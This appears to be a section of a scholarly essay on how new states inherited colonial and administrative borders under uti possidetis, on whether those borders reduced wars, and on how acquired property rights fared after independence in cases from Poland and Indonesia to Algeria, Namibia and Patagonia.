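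If this view is right, governments will choose the best-known line even when someone could draw a better one, and they will struggle to agree where several lines are well known. The former Soviet republics fit both expectations. In December 1991, eleven of them promised to respect their "existing" borders without attaching a map. But Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan later relied on Soviet documents from different decades, and took more than thirty years to settle their border. In Spanish America, colonial districts overlapped, which often gave each side its own old line to cite.

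Boonen (2015), in *Borders in dispute*, rejects this explanation. She points out that Spanish American leaders could choose whether to build their states from viceroyalties, audiencias, presidencies or provinces, and that they regarded the lines as open to change. After the First World War, peacemakers drew new borders on strategic, economic and ethnic grounds, although they had many old lines to choose from. She thinks diplomats returned to old boundaries after 1945 because the killing that accompanied the partitions of India and Palestine convinced them that dividing land by nationality was dangerous. Seymour (2013), in *Sovereignty, territory and authority*, also mentions that the OAU's founders had witnessed the partition of India.

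Boonen's history is good evidence that old boundaries do not always stand out. It is weaker evidence against Schelling, who recognised that what people find obvious depends on their shared experience. If the violence in India made ethnic borders look dangerous, it could also have made colonial borders the natural alternative. Her argument and the focal-point explanation may therefore be two accounts of the same change.

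Some African lines may also have been easier to accept than their reputation suggests. In *African Borders*, Foucher calls it a myth that Europeans took no account of the local political situation. Herbst had to correct his own article for citing Touval as saying that the colonial powers ignored local politics altogether, when Touval had written only that this sometimes happened.

An old boundary is useful as a focal point only to governments that would rather agree than fight. Somalia and Serbia both knew where the old lines ran, but that gave them no reason to accept them.

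### Rulers and the units they already governed

The people who negotiated these borders usually held jobs that depended on the borders. A party leader who had just become president of Upper Volta had a parliament, a treasury and an army, and would lose them if the country merged with its neighbours or broke up. The historian Frederick Cooper, quoted by Seymour, writes that African rulers tried "to fix themselves in positions of power within territorial states". According to Herbst, Julius Nyerere, one of those rulers, compared the OAU to a trade union of leaders.

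If this explanation is right, leaders should defend whichever unit they govern and lose interest in rival ones. The change in African opinion between 1958 and 1964 fits well, because party leaders stopped calling for the borders to be abolished once they were in office. The colonies of French West Africa became separate states, although Jackson and Rosberg note that they could have become independent as one state if African leaders had agreed on it. The agreements of December 1991 also fit, since the men who signed them ran union republics, and the leaders of Abkhazia and Karabakh had no vote.

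A recognised border also let a government hold territory at little expense. European rulers had to garrison their frontiers or risk losing them to a neighbour. Herbst argues that African leaders saw their boundaries as a "tremendous asset", because other governments accepted their authority over countryside that their officials barely reached. If they had replaced the colonial lines with a rule based on actual control, many would have had to give up land.

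Jackson and Rosberg are more generous to the same leaders. They think Pan-Africanism gave the colonies legitimacy, because independence for each colony was the only practical way to free the continent. That is plausible for the 1960s. But Nkrumah was also a Pan-Africanist, and he concluded from the same beliefs that the borders should be made irrelevant. Pan-Africanism therefore can't explain much about why other leaders chose to keep them.

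Rulers' wish to stay in office explains why few governments agreed to merge or divide their countries. There were exceptions. The government of British Somaliland gave up its independence after five days to join the former Italian territory, and Venezuela and New Granada merged into Gran Colombia. A more serious problem is that this motive does not explain why governments left their neighbours alone, since a ruler can keep his own country and still try to take part of another, as Chile did in the War of the Pacific. An explanation of that restraint must also consider what governments feared their neighbours would do in return.

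### Recognition and its benefits

A territory needs other governments to treat it as a state. Jackson and Rosberg compare Lesotho with Transkei, one of the black "homelands" that South Africa declared independent under apartheid. Transkei governed itself about as well as some recognised African states, but only South Africa recognised it, so it could not join international organisations. The Kingdom of Buganda had an even better historical claim because it was older than the surrounding British colony of Uganda, but no government recognised it when it declared independence in 1960.

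Recognition also brought aid, weapons and contracts. Seymour argues that this reduced the rewards of conquest, because other governments were unlikely to recognise land taken by force. Many rebels tried to capture the existing state or share in its benefits, since a recognised government in the capital was worth more than an unrecognised one in the provinces. Outside powers usually supported the existing borders. Britain and the Soviet Union, for example, both helped Nigeria against Biafra.

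If recognition was decisive, governments should accept the old lines when someone can withhold recognition from them. Yugoslavia fits this explanation best, because the EC invited the republics to apply for recognition on condition that they respected existing borders. Spanish America fits it much less well. The United States recognised most of the republics there in the 1820s without requiring them to adopt a border rule, and European jurists long doubted that the rule was law. The explanation is also weak for Cairo, where the leaders making the promise already ran recognised states. Even in the Soviet case, Russia and Ukraine accepted their border in August 1991, months before the EC set conditions.

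The end of the Cold War tested the borders again, because African governments lost much of their superpower support. Herbst suggested in 1992 that the old borders might not survive. Noema's *The Surprising Durability Of Africa's Colonial Borders* quotes a similar forecast by the Kenyan scholar Ali Mazrui, who expected most African states either to divide along ethnic lines or to join larger unions over the next century. More than thirty years later, hardly any have done so. Seymour found only two changes after 1989, in Eritrea and South Sudan, both with the consent of the state that lost territory. He thinks Chinese engagement and the American war on terror gave weak governments new outside support. That may be true, but the explanation is hard to disprove if any kind of foreign involvement can count as support for the borders.

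### Who accepted and who refused

The governments below had different reasons for accepting or rejecting the inherited line.

| Government | Land it could claim | What it could lose | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, 1963 | Little | Regions that might secede | Accepted all existing African boundaries |
| Kenya, 1963 | Little | The Northern Frontier District | Accepted the colonial line |
| Somalia, 1963 | Somali areas of three territories | Little, though Ethiopia mentioned claims | Rejected the colonial lines |
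| Morocco, 1963 | Mauritania and part of the Algerian Sahara | Little | Rejected the colonial lines |
| Russia, 1991 | Crimea and northern Kazakhstan | Chechnya and other autonomous units | Threatened to reopen borders, then accepted them |
| Serbia, 1991 | Serb areas of Croatia and Bosnia | Kosovo | Refused to let internal lines become borders |
| Brazil, 1851–1867 | Land its people held beyond the old treaty lines | Little | Insisted on possession |

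Exposure to claims explains why the African governments, and Russia in 1991, accepted the existing lines. Serbia is the clearest exception, because Milošević seemed to have as much reason for caution as Yeltsin. If Serbs could leave Croatia, Albanians could argue that they should be free to leave Serbia. But the Albanians had no army in 1991, and Serbia had just taken away Kosovo's autonomy without losing control of the province, so an Albanian claim was unlikely to succeed and didn't deter Serbia. Serbia could also count on the federal army's increasing support for the Serbs in Croatia, and many Serbs cared far more about those districts than about an ordinary strip of borderland. The simple game leaves out unequal power and attachment to land, and including them makes Serbia's refusal much less surprising.

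Morocco's position in 1963 was close to that of the net claimant in the game, but its later conduct fits less well. It recognised Mauritania in 1969 and signed a border treaty with Algeria in 1972, but then moved into Western Sahara while Spain was still leaving. Western Sahara had colonial boundaries, but it had no independent government that could join the OAU and demand protection. Most OAU members opposed Morocco but could not dislodge it. When the organisation admitted the Sahrawi republic that Morocco was fighting, Morocco left and stayed out for more than thirty years. It suffered diplomatically but kept most of the land, so the punishment was too weak to change its mind.

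Brazil and its neighbours had no common former ruler whose decrees could settle the border. Brazil was also stronger than most of its neighbours, and its settlers were still moving west. A neighbour that held out for the old treaties might have found more Brazilians on its land ten years later. Accepting possession at least gave it a line at which Brazil agreed to stop. Ratner cites the jurist Eduardo Jiménez de Aréchaga, who thought Brazil's version of the rule was "exactly contrary to what was intended". The governments that signed treaties with Brazil do not seem to have felt bound to one version. Boonen notes that Peru and Bolivia both accepted possession with Brazil, but Peru used the colonial rule with Ecuador, and Bolivia accepted colonial limits in its arbitration with Peru. Each pair of neighbours apparently settled on the rule that suited its circumstances and bargaining power.

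### Accepting a rule and having it imposed

An agreement is likely to last longer when governments accept it because they expect to gain from their neighbours' restraint. They then have a reason to keep the rule even if nobody is watching, whereas a rule imposed by outsiders restrains a government only as long as those outsiders can reward or punish it.

Few governments accepted inherited borders purely by choice or purely under pressure. The OAU had no army to enforce the Cairo pledge to respect those borders, and most of its members wanted the rule, but other governments imposed it on Somalia. African states could do this because there were few dissenters, and most of the dissenters' neighbours had their own reasons to resist them.

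The rule faced stronger opposition in Yugoslavia, where the government that rejected it, Serbia's, had the backing of the strongest army in the region. The EC could offer or withhold recognition, but in 1991 it had no force ready to defend the borders. Owen's complaint about the refusal to discuss borders is largely that outsiders imposed a rule on a government they could not yet force to obey it. Serbia accepted the old borders in 1995 and 1996, after sanctions and Croatian victories had made resistance much harder to sustain.

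It can be hard to tell which kind of acceptance a government has given. Russia's signature on the 1990s treaties looked like real acceptance, and it may have been until Russia's interests changed. Armenia accepted the Soviet line after losing a war, and Azerbaijan has demanded a new Armenian constitution, which suggests it doubts that a later Armenian government would keep Pashinyan's promise.

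## Whether inherited borders led to fewer wars

The leaders who met in Cairo in 1964 kept the colonial borders largely to avoid fighting over them. African armies have seldom fought to move a border since then, but they might have fought as rarely over different borders. Political scientists have tried to test this by comparing many borders and territorial claims, and their results depend a good deal on which ones they compare.

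### New borders on old lines

In their 2011 article, Carter and Goemans compared the new international borders created by secession, partition or force in the twentieth century. Borders that followed an earlier administrative frontier had fewer territorial disputes afterwards than those that did not. When a dispute did arise on one of them, the risk of a military confrontation was also much lower.

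Carter and Goemans found that the disputes that remained along old lines were less likely than average to lead to confrontation. This is a little surprising, because if an old line helped only by making ownership clear, it should prevent the easy disputes and leave the bitter, more dangerous ones. Perhaps old lines also make it easier for people on both sides to coordinate, or perhaps the neighbours who kept them were on better terms to begin with.

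Their category is also wider than *uti possidetis juris* because it includes old external frontiers as well as internal ones, so the finding applies to old boundaries in general. A legal rule might make governments more willing to use such boundaries, but this comparison doesn't measure that.

Carter and Goemans (2014) argued in *The temporal dynamics of new international borders* that a new border becomes stable as people on both sides learn to work with it, and that much of this learning happens before independence if the border was already a colonial or provincial limit. They found that such borders became stable much faster than others.

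This early advantage matters because new governments are often weak in their first years. It also means researchers need to compare borders of the same age. A border created in 1991 may look more troubled in 2000 than one created in 1960 simply because it is younger.

### Spanish America compared with other regions

The evidence is less favourable in Spanish America, where the rule began. Hensel, Allison and Khanani (2006), in *Territorial Integrity Treaties, Uti Possidetis, and Armed Conflict over Territory*, studied territorial claims rather than borders, covering the Americas and Western Europe from 1816 to 2001. They counted a claim whenever official representatives of two governments openly demanded the same piece of land. They then examined which claims led to a militarised dispute, anything from a threat or troop build-up to open war, and which led to one that killed more than 100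 people in battle.

Some land is more worth fighting for, so they scored each claim from 0 to 12. They checked both governments against six descriptions, such as having ethnic ties to the land or valuable resources there, and added a point for each match. They also allowed for recent fighting over the same land, the balance of power, and whether both governments were democratic.

After these adjustments, claims between former Spanish colonies were more likely than others to become militarised, but less likely to lead to more than 100 deaths. The first result is shaky, because chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 3 per cent of the time in one version of the calculation but nearly 14 per cent of the time in two others. The result for deaths is firmer, with a probability under 2 per cent in every version.

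Hensel and colleagues tested whether the rule's effect grew as more governments accepted it, as it should have if the rule kept these conflicts small. They divided the period at the Lima congress of 1848, the Swiss award of 1922 and the start of the Organization of American States in 1951, and found no systematic difference between the resulting periods. They admit that the dates are a crude measure, because none of the nineteenth-century treaties that might have recorded growing acceptance of the rule came into force.

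Geography may explain the low death toll just as well. Hensel and colleagues cite the political scientist Jorge Domínguez and his co-authors, who argue that governments with little money found it cheaper to honour the old lines than to contest them across the Andes or through dense forest. That terrain would also have made it hard to supply an army. It could therefore explain both why governments accepted the rule and why they fought only small wars, even if the rule itself did not reduce the fighting. The comparison group also included Western Europe, where large armies stood much closer together.

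Another limitation is that the study includes a border only after a government has made a claim, which could hide some of the rule's success. It leaves out borders where both republics accepted the colonial line without dispute, and the claims it includes are the ones the rule failed to prevent. Norman Hill, an American scholar of territorial claims, had seen this difficulty by 1945. He thought nobody could tell whether the doctrine had reduced the number of disputes in Latin America, though he was certain it had caused many.

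The number of times the rule failed depends on what counts as a failure. Domínguez and his co-authors find that it held with six exceptions, the last in 1941, when Peru invaded Ecuador. The two countries fought over their border again in 1995, so the list would be longer if it included every armed clash.

### When there are several old lines

Carter and Goemans treat an old frontier as helping to prevent conflict, but Europe's history gives reason for caution because many places there have had several frontiers. In *The Historical Origins of Territorial Disputes*, Abramson and Carter (2016) mapped European boundaries from the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 to the start of the French Revolution in 1789 and compared them with the territorial claims governments made after the Congress of Vienna redrew the map in 1815. They found that competing historical boundaries made later claims more likely.

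One possible reason is that rulers had always fought over valuable land, so both old boundaries and new claims tended to appear there. Abramson and Carter prefer the explanation that an abandoned boundary continues to shape how people on either side deal with one another, and that a leader can gain by claiming land up to it. According to the online appendix to *The Historical Origins of Territorial Disputes*, leaders made more claims along boundaries that were more recent and had lasted longer as international borders.

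Old lines seem to have reduced conflict in Carter and Goemans's sample, but Spanish America had many disputes, possibly because neighbours there often had several old lines to cite. A critical date lets a judge set the earlier lines aside, but governments can still claim them, as Russia did in Crimea.

### Did peaceful neighbours choose the old lines?

All these comparisons share a problem. Governments or their outside advisers chose where the borders would run, and they may have kept the old line mainly where war was already unlikely.

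Inherited borders can appear to prevent war even when they have no effect, if friendly neighbours are more likely to keep them. In a hypothetical set of 100 borders, half are between friendly governments and half between enemies. Wherever the border runs, 10 per cent of friendly pairs and 50 per cent of hostile pairs go to war. If 40 of the 50 friendly pairs but only 20 of the 50 hostile pairs keep the old line, there will be 14 wars across the 60 old lines (4 between friends and 10 between enemies), a rate of 23 per cent. There will be 16 wars across the 40 new lines (1 and 15), a rate of 40 per cent. A researcher who looked only at those rates would conclude that keeping the old line nearly halves the risk of war.

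The bias could also run in the opposite direction, making old lines look worse than they are. The Czechs and Slovaks trusted each other enough to exchange hamlets, whereas enemies may keep the old line because they can't agree on anything else.

Borders made by force are a bigger worry. When fighting stops, the new line often runs where the armies stood, as in Korea in 1953. Such a line departs from older frontiers because of a war, and the hostility behind that war may well cause another. Carter and Goemans included borders that resulted from force, so this hostility could explain some of the difference they found.

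The date of independence also matters, because conquest became rarer everywhere after 1945. Hensel and colleagues report Zacher's finding that about 80 per cent of territorial wars before 1945 ended with land changing hands, compared with 30 per cent from 1946 to 2000. Zacher warned that he had used different criteria for including wars in the two periods, but this is unlikely to explain the whole fall. Most African and Asian colonies became independent in the later period, so their borders were more likely to last whether or not they followed colonial lines.

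Another result in the same paper shows how hard it can be to tell whether treaties affect disputes or disputes lead states to sign treaties. Hensel and colleagues calculated the average number of treaties protecting territory that states worldwide had joined each year. The number of militarised disputes over land rose with membership in treaties that banned only the taking of land by force, but fell with membership in treaties that made broader promises to respect territorial integrity, like the one in the OAU Charter.

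They don't conclude that the narrower treaties caused fighting, because South American governments signed two of them in the 1930s in response to wars already under way. The broader promises may be a result of peace rather than its cause, since governments may be readier to make them once they have settled most of their quarrels.

### What a fair comparison would need

An ideal experiment would randomly assign pairs of neighbouring states with similar histories, armies and populations to keep or replace their inherited border. Researchers can't do this, so they have to look for places where something unrelated to the neighbours' relations decided whether the border stayed.

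Brazil shares a continent with the Spanish American republics but used the rival rule, *uti possidetis de facto*, and it has fought few wars over its borders since the 1860s. This relative peace can't show that possession works as well as title, because Brazil was also much stronger than most of its neighbours. Hensel and colleagues found that unequal rivals were less likely to fight than evenly matched ones.

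A better approach is to compare different stretches of the same border, since the two governments are the same in each case. Mali and Burkina Faso agreed on most of their border and fought over a part where French records were unclear. This suggests that clear records helped. But this is only one border, and the unclear stretch may have differed in other ways, such as how much herders depended on its pools.

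The published studies try to make fair comparisons mostly by adjusting for measured differences. Hensel and colleagues adjust for the value of the land and the balance of power. Abramson and Carter adjust for latitude and longitude, which makes it less likely that their results only reflect old boundaries that happened to run through troubled regions. These adjustments cannot fully capture how much two governments trusted each other when they chose their border, which may matter more than any of the measured factors. It is reasonable to believe that a clear, undisputed old border lowers the risk of war between neighbours, but the size of the effect is uncertain. There is much less evidence that the legal rule had a separate effect.

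### Wars inside states

The wars discussed so far were between states, but most people killed in recent wars died in civil wars. In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin counted 25 wars between states from 1945 to 1999, with about 3.3 million battle deaths. Roughly 127 civil wars in the same years killed at least 16 million people. A border rule that prevented some wars between states but made civil wars more likely could easily do more harm than good.

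Critics of inherited borders believe that guaranteeing them contributed to civil wars in Africa. Boaz Atzili argues in *When Good Fences Make Bad Neighbors* (2006) that the threat of conquest once forced rulers to raise taxes and build armies. A government with guaranteed borders could survive without doing either, and rebels could grow strong in the areas it neglected. Atzili adds that such civil wars can spread to neighbouring countries. In the Congo war that began in 1998, armies from half a dozen African countries fought on Congolese territory, but the borders did not change.

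The Nigerian historian A. I. Asiwaju counted 177 ethnic groups divided by African borders. A divided group may be a small minority in each of two countries, with little influence on either government. If its members can't secede, they may fight for control of the government instead.

Neighbouring governments could take part in these wars without openly attacking anyone. In the 1990s Sudan armed rebels in Uganda while Uganda helped rebels in southern Sudan. Neither government was trying to move the border, so a study of territorial disputes would leave out most of this violence. The low number of recorded wars between African states may therefore be partly due to how researchers classify wars.

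Chemng'orem and Niyitunga (2025) credit the rule with Africa's early stability but argue that it also entrenched colonial arrangements and made peaceful changes to borders harder. They favour regional agreements that interpret the rule according to local circumstances. Their complaint about peaceful changes has some merit, because although neighbours may already move a border by consent, the government that holds the land has little reason to bargain when every other government supports its title.

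It is much harder to show that the borders caused the civil wars. Poverty, weak administration and Cold War arms supplies were common in the same countries, and each could encourage rebellion wherever the borders ran. Fearon and Laitin found that, after allowing for income, ethnically diverse countries were no more prone to civil war than others. Somalia, whose people mostly share a language and religion, had one of Africa's longest civil wars. Rwanda and Burundi, which both grew out of precolonial kingdoms, suffered mass killings.

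Rwanda also shows how misleading measures of divided peoples can be. The economists Alberto Alesina, William Easterly and Janina Matuszeski count everyone in Rwanda as belonging to a group that a border divides, because Hutu and Tutsi also live in neighbouring countries. But the killers and victims in the 1994 genocide lived in the same villages, and no plausible border could have separated them.

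The threat of conquest does not reliably produce a strong state either. Mexico lost about half its territory to the United States in 1848 and was fighting a civil war ten years later. Atzili's argument may fit early modern Europe better than it fits countries whose rulers could buy weapons abroad with customs revenue.

Drawing state borders around ethnic groups might not have removed the violence either. Depetris-Chauvin and Özak (2020), in *Borderline Disorder*, studied the historical borders between African ethnic groups, which often run through the middle of a modern country. Because some peoples live in more violent areas than others, they divided each homeland into small artificial regions and compared regions within the same homeland. They also used a statistical method meant to isolate the effect of the ethnic border from other causes of conflict. Regions crossed by such a border were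 27 percentage points more likely to have conflict and 7.9 points more likely to be where a conflict began.

The study found that competition for farmland was one reason for conflict along these ethnic borders. If African leaders had moved their frontiers there, farmers would still have wanted the same fields, and each side might have had an army supporting it. But an international border might also have kept the groups apart. The study can't show which is more likely, because it measures conflict under Africa's existing borders.

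Eritrea and South Sudan are the main African cases in which separation followed a long civil war. Eritrea and Ethiopia went to war in 1998, five years after Eritrea's independence, over a border based on colonial treaties, and tens of thousands of soldiers died. South Sudan fell into civil war in December 2013, less than two and a half years after it left Sudan.

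## What the rule did not protect

Even where an inherited border kept the peace between two states, it settled only which government ruled on each side, not who owned the fields. The "law" in *uti possidetis juris* is the old ruler's "constitutional or administrative law", in the words of the 1992 judgment that Yusuf quotes. This law determines which officials govern a village, but ownership is a matter of property law. For example, France has jurisdiction over a flat in Paris and can tax it even if a Canadian owns it.

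A new government takes over most of the old ruler's public property, such as barracks and railways, along with the territory. Private property comes under a separate doctrine called *acquired rights*, which holds that someone who owned a farm under the old government still owns it under the new one.

### The German settlers in Poland

The best-known statement of the doctrine comes from a dispute about Germans in western Poland. Under a law of 1886, the Prussian state bought land in its Polish provinces and sold it as farms to German settlers to make the region more German. A settler paid a deposit and then a fixed rent. He had to begin cultivating within six months, live on the farm, and ask the state's permission before selling it. He became the full legal owner only when the state formally conveyed the land to him (*Auflassung*).

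After the First World War, Poland received the territory, along with the German state's property there. It accepted the titles of 17,240 settlers who had completed the *Auflassung* before the armistice of 11 November 1918. The land register still named the Prussian state as owner of the remaining farms. Under a law of 14 July 1920, Polish officials replaced Prussia's name with the Polish treasury's and moved to evict the settlers. The Council of the League of Nations asked the League's court whether Poland could do this.

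The Permanent Court of International Justice sided with the settlers in its 1923 advisory opinion, *Settlers of German origin in the territory ceded by Germany to Poland*. It wrote that "private rights acquired under existing law do not cease on a change of sovereignty". German civil law still applied in the region, and the Court thought it made no sense for the law to survive without the rights people had acquired under it. The settlers had given money and labour in exchange for rights that they could enforce in court even before the *Auflassung* (formal conveyance). Poland therefore had to honour the contracts, although the peace treaty did not expressly require it to.

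Poland's main objection was that Prussia had created these farms to weaken the Polish population. The peace treaty already excused Poland from Germany's debts for the colonisation, and Poland argued that it should be excused from the contracts too. The judges replied that this clause concerned public debt, that the seller's political motive did not take away the buyer's rights, and that no settlement scheme could have worked unless settlers felt secure on their land. Poland also complained that inflation had made the rents almost worthless. But many other people had gained from inflation in the same way, and the judges saw no reason to cancel only the Germans' contracts.

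In the opinion, the judges declined to consider when a state may cancel private rights by law. They could avoid the question because Poland had promised in a 1919 treaty to treat all its citizens equally, and the 1920 law singled out the settlers, who were by then Polish citizens. The doctrine therefore helped an owner if a new government claimed that his title had lapsed when sovereignty changed, but it helped him much less if the government accepted his title and then expropriated every large farm in the country.

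The opinion did not bind Poland either. Motta concludes in *The Permanent Court of Justice and the German Minority in Poland (1923–1934)* that political interests prevailed despite the judges' efforts.

### Bedjaoui's two arguments

Most new states after 1945 came out of colonial empires, and few had signed anything like Poland's treaty. Their governments also had a stronger version of Poland's objection, because colonial officials had often taken the settlers' land from local people. Protecting every right acquired under existing law meant preserving the results of laws that the colonised had no say in making.

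Mohammed Bedjaoui, the legal adviser to Algeria's provisional government, had to deal with borders and property in the same negotiations. In 1961 France proposed to give northern Algeria independence and keep the Sahara, where French companies had found oil. Bedjaoui answered that French law itself had made the Sahara part of Algeria. France also wanted Algeria to keep the Oil Code of 1958, which set out the companies' rights. Bedjaoui argued that a law imposed by an occupier could not bind an independent state, and he offered to guarantee only "legitimately acquired rights".

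Bedjaoui was relying on French law for the border but rejecting it for the oil. The two positions can be reconciled because, as the judges in the Mali case later explained, a new state uses colonial law only as evidence of where the border ran, which does not commit it to keeping the rest of that law. That reasoning does not show that private rights had lapsed, so Bedjaoui needed a separate argument. He developed one at the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of lawyers that drafts general rules for states.

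The commission made him its rapporteur on how new states succeed to property, debts and similar matters. In his first report, in 1968, he cast doubt on rights acquired in what he called the *période suspecte*, a French legal term for the time just before a bankruptcy, when a debtor may be giving away what he owes to others. A departing colonial power might likewise hand out generous concessions. One member of the commission thought he generalised too much, and said that the law should protect new states but also give some protection to the other states concerned and their nationals.

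Bedjaoui's second report, in 1969, was entirely about acquired rights. He argued that a new state does not receive its powers from the old one, so it owes nothing to holders of the old ruler's grants unless it recognises those grants or has agreed to do so by treaty. He added that poor countries could not afford full compensation, and that a duty to pay it would leave them independent in name only. *The Concept of Acquired Rights in International Law* (2009) reports "marked turbulence" in the commission's usually serene debates. The members never settled the question. Bedjaoui's next four reports dealt with public property, and the resulting 1983 convention on state property, archives and debts has never come into force.

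His argument from poverty is a good reason for reducing or delaying compensation, but a weaker one for paying nothing, particularly to a shopkeeper who had bought his premises at the market price. By then, governments disagreed mostly about how much to pay. In 1962 the United Nations General Assembly recognised that states could nationalise foreign property if they paid "appropriate" compensation, while the United States and other Western governments had long demanded "prompt, adequate and effective" payment. In a 1974 charter, the Assembly's majority left the amount largely to the law of the state taking the property.

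### Indonesia, 1957–59

When the Netherlands recognised its independence in 1949, Indonesia agreed to respect the rights of Dutch firms and to expropriate them only in the public interest and with compensation. These firms still dominated plantations, shipping and banking. The two governments could not agree on western New Guinea, which the Dutch kept. Indonesia claimed it as part of the former Dutch East Indies, which was in substance an argument from *uti possidetis juris*.

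At the end of November 1957, a resolution supporting talks on New Guinea failed to win a two-thirds majority in the UN General Assembly. Within days, Indonesian trade unions began occupying Dutch offices and estates, and the army soon took control of them. Most of the roughly 50,000 Dutch citizens in the country left. A law of December 1958 nationalised the Dutch firms with effect from 3 December 1957, and the government applied it to several hundred companies over the next year or so.

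The former owners of tobacco plantations in Sumatra tried to recover their crop when it arrived for sale in Bremen. A German appeal court rejected their claim in 1959. It accepted that Indonesia had singled out the Dutch, but held that a formerly colonised people could treat its former rulers differently from other foreigners. The Permanent Court had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Poland, although it was applying a treaty that promised equality.

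Indonesia agreed in 1966, under a new government, to pay 600 million guilders in instalments. The payments ran from 1973 to 2003 and came to far less than the owners had claimed. Indonesia had obtained western New Guinea in 1963, and so held everything inside the Dutch colonial border. But it did not respect the borders of others, and in 1975 it invaded East Timor, which had been Portuguese.

### Algeria, 1962–63

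In the Évian Agreements of March 1962, Algeria's provisional government promised to respect acquired rights and not to take anyone's property without fair compensation fixed in advance. France agreed to pay part of the cost if Algeria nationalised land. Both sides expected most of the million Europeans to stay, but violence by French extremists and by Algerians drove most of them out within months, and they left their houses and farms behind.

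Europeans had owned about 2.7 million hectares in Algeria, including much of the best farmland. Labourers took over many of the abandoned estates to save the harvest, and the new government had little to gain by stopping them. In March 1963 the prime minister, Ahmed Ben Bella, issued decrees that legalised the takeover of vacant property and put the workers in charge. On 1 October he nationalised the farms of the settlers who had stayed. The settlers' compensation came mainly from the French budget, under a 1970 law and later ones, and covered only part of their losses.

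The war with Morocco began that same October. Algeria was defending a border that France had drawn in the Sahara while taking the last farms that French citizens held under French law. Ben Bella probably would not have seen a contradiction, because he regarded the settlers' titles as a continuation of the original seizure of Algerian land and believed Morocco was attempting another seizure.

The oil companies kept their holdings longer than the farmers did. Algeria needed their skills and the French market. It renegotiated their concessions in 1965 and took a controlling share, with compensation, in 1971. Algeria and France also bargained over public debts. In December 1966 Algeria agreed to pay 400 million francs. Bedjaoui presented this as part of a wider deal in which France would buy Algerian oil and wine.

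### Zaire, 1973

On 30 November 1973, thirteen years after Zaire's independence, President Mobutu Sese Seko announced that Zairians would take over foreign-owned plantations, shops and small factories. The takeovers came too long after independence to be blamed on a sudden flight of owners. Around 2,000 businesses changed hands. Many had belonged to Greek, Portuguese, Belgian and South Asian families, and many of the new owners were politicians and officials. Mobutu himself acquired a large group of plantations.

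The new owners were supposed to pay for the businesses over ten years. Some sold the stock and closed the shop, and shortages spread. In 1975 and 1976 Mobutu invited the former owners back, offering them first 40 and then 60 per cent of their old businesses. He reversed much of the policy because it damaged the economy, and the doctrine of acquired rights had little influence on his decision. Throughout this period Zaire kept the Belgian colonial borders and did not try to annex its neighbours' land.

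### Why Namibia's farmers kept their land

Namibia became independent from South Africa on 21 March 1990, after a guerrilla war led by the South West Africa People's Organisation (SWAPO), which had promised to redistribute land. White farmers nevertheless kept most of theirs. In 2018, white Namibians still owned about 70 per cent of the country's commercial farmland, or some 28 million hectares, although they were a small minority of the population. The government bought farms from willing sellers and expropriated very few.

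One reason is that SWAPO could not write the constitution alone. In 1982 the Western governments mediating the conflict persuaded the parties to accept a set of principles, including protection against losing property without just compensation. SWAPO later won 41 of the 72 seats in the assembly that drafted the constitution, short of the two-thirds it needed to adopt one. The constitution requires just compensation for expropriated property and forbids amendments that weaken fundamental rights.

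But Algeria had made a promise too. It probably mattered more that Namibia's owners were still there. They ran the farms, employed the workers and paid taxes, so removing them would have done immediate economic harm. Algeria had already suffered that harm when the settlers fled, and its government had only to decide who would get the land.

Zimbabwe's experience suggests that even this was not enough. White farmers stayed after independence in 1980, under a constitution that restricted land seizures for ten years, and they kept most of their land for another ten. President Robert Mugabe's government began taking it on a large scale in 2000, after he lost a referendum and faced the first serious challenge to his rule. He could give the land to supporters, even though the seizures badly damaged farming. SWAPO faced no comparable challenge to its rule in Namibia's first decades.

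The owners in all these countries lacked a protection that neighbouring states had, the threat of retaliation in kind. A government that claimed part of its neighbour's territory could face a claim in return, but Indonesia had no plantations in the Netherlands for the Dutch to seize. The former ruler could stop aid, refuse loans or boycott exports, and these threats sometimes worked, but it could seldom send an army. Britain and France tried that in 1956 after Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company, but American pressure forced them to withdraw.

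### Communities that lost their commons

Protecting settlers' property could also mean rejecting an older claim to the same land. Much of Namibia's commercial farmland had belonged to the Herero and Nama peoples. German colonial forces killed tens of thousands of them between 1904 and 1908, and the authorities confiscated their land. A national conference in 1991 decided that Namibia could not restore ancestral land in full, so property rights at independence, like borders, took precedence over earlier claims.

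The Spanish American republics gave indigenous owners even less protection. Some communities held written grants of common land from the Spanish Crown, so the doctrine of acquired rights should have covered them as well as it covered German settlers. But El Salvador's government abolished communal landholding in 1881 and 1882, and much of the land went to coffee growers. A century later, the International Court of Justice still used grants of this kind to help establish El Salvador's border.

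### Araucanía and Patagonia

Other peoples had never come under Spanish rule. The Mapuche, whom the Spanish called Araucanians, held the land south of the Biobío River in what is now Chile, and related groups lived across the Andes on the pampas and in northern Patagonia. Spain had failed to conquer the Mapuche and had made treaties with them from 1641 onwards. Chile also made a treaty with them in 1825.

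None of this affected the border, because under the republics' rule, as the Swiss award of 1922 later described it, even unconquered land already counted as theirs. In many other places, denying that land was *terra nullius* helped the people who lived on it. The International Court of Justice advised in 1975 that outsiders had generally acquired land with organised inhabitants through agreements with local rulers. In Spanish America, the denial meant that the land already belonged to the republic.

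Alejandro Álvarez, the jurist who did most to present *uti possidetis* as an American achievement, described it mainly as a barrier against Europe. Lorente Sariñena objects that this description hid what the rule did to the indigenous population. The republics enlarged their territory by revoking treaties with Indian nations, and then declared Araucanians, Pampas and Apaches citizens, a legal fiction that did them more harm than good. She also quotes Álvarez's opinion that the Creoles, Americans of Spanish descent, were "the only thinking part of the population".

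Legal title did not make the governments feel secure. In 1860 a French lawyer, Orélie-Antoine de Tounens, persuaded some Mapuche leaders to accept him as king of Araucanía. Chilean soldiers arrested him in 1862. His kingdom was never a serious threat, but it let supporters of conquest argue that France might one day take an interest in land that Chile claimed but did not control. Chile moved its line of forts south during the 1860s, and a law of 1866 treated most of the land behind them as state property. The Chilean army completed the occupation in 1883. Over the next few decades, officials granted the Mapuche about 500,000 hectares in some 3,000 reserves, around a twentieth of what they had held, and sold or gave most of the rest to settlers.

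Argentina paid for its conquest by selling the land in advance. A law of October 1878 authorised the government to raise 1.6 million pesos by issuing 4,000 shares at 400 pesos each. Each share entitled the buyer to 2,500 hectares once the army had taken the land, for a total of 10 million hectares. General Julio Roca led about 6,000 soldiers south in 1879. His government reported killing 1,313 warriors and capturing more than 10,000 women and children, many of whom the authorities sent to work as servants or labourers far from home. Further campaigns continued until 1885.

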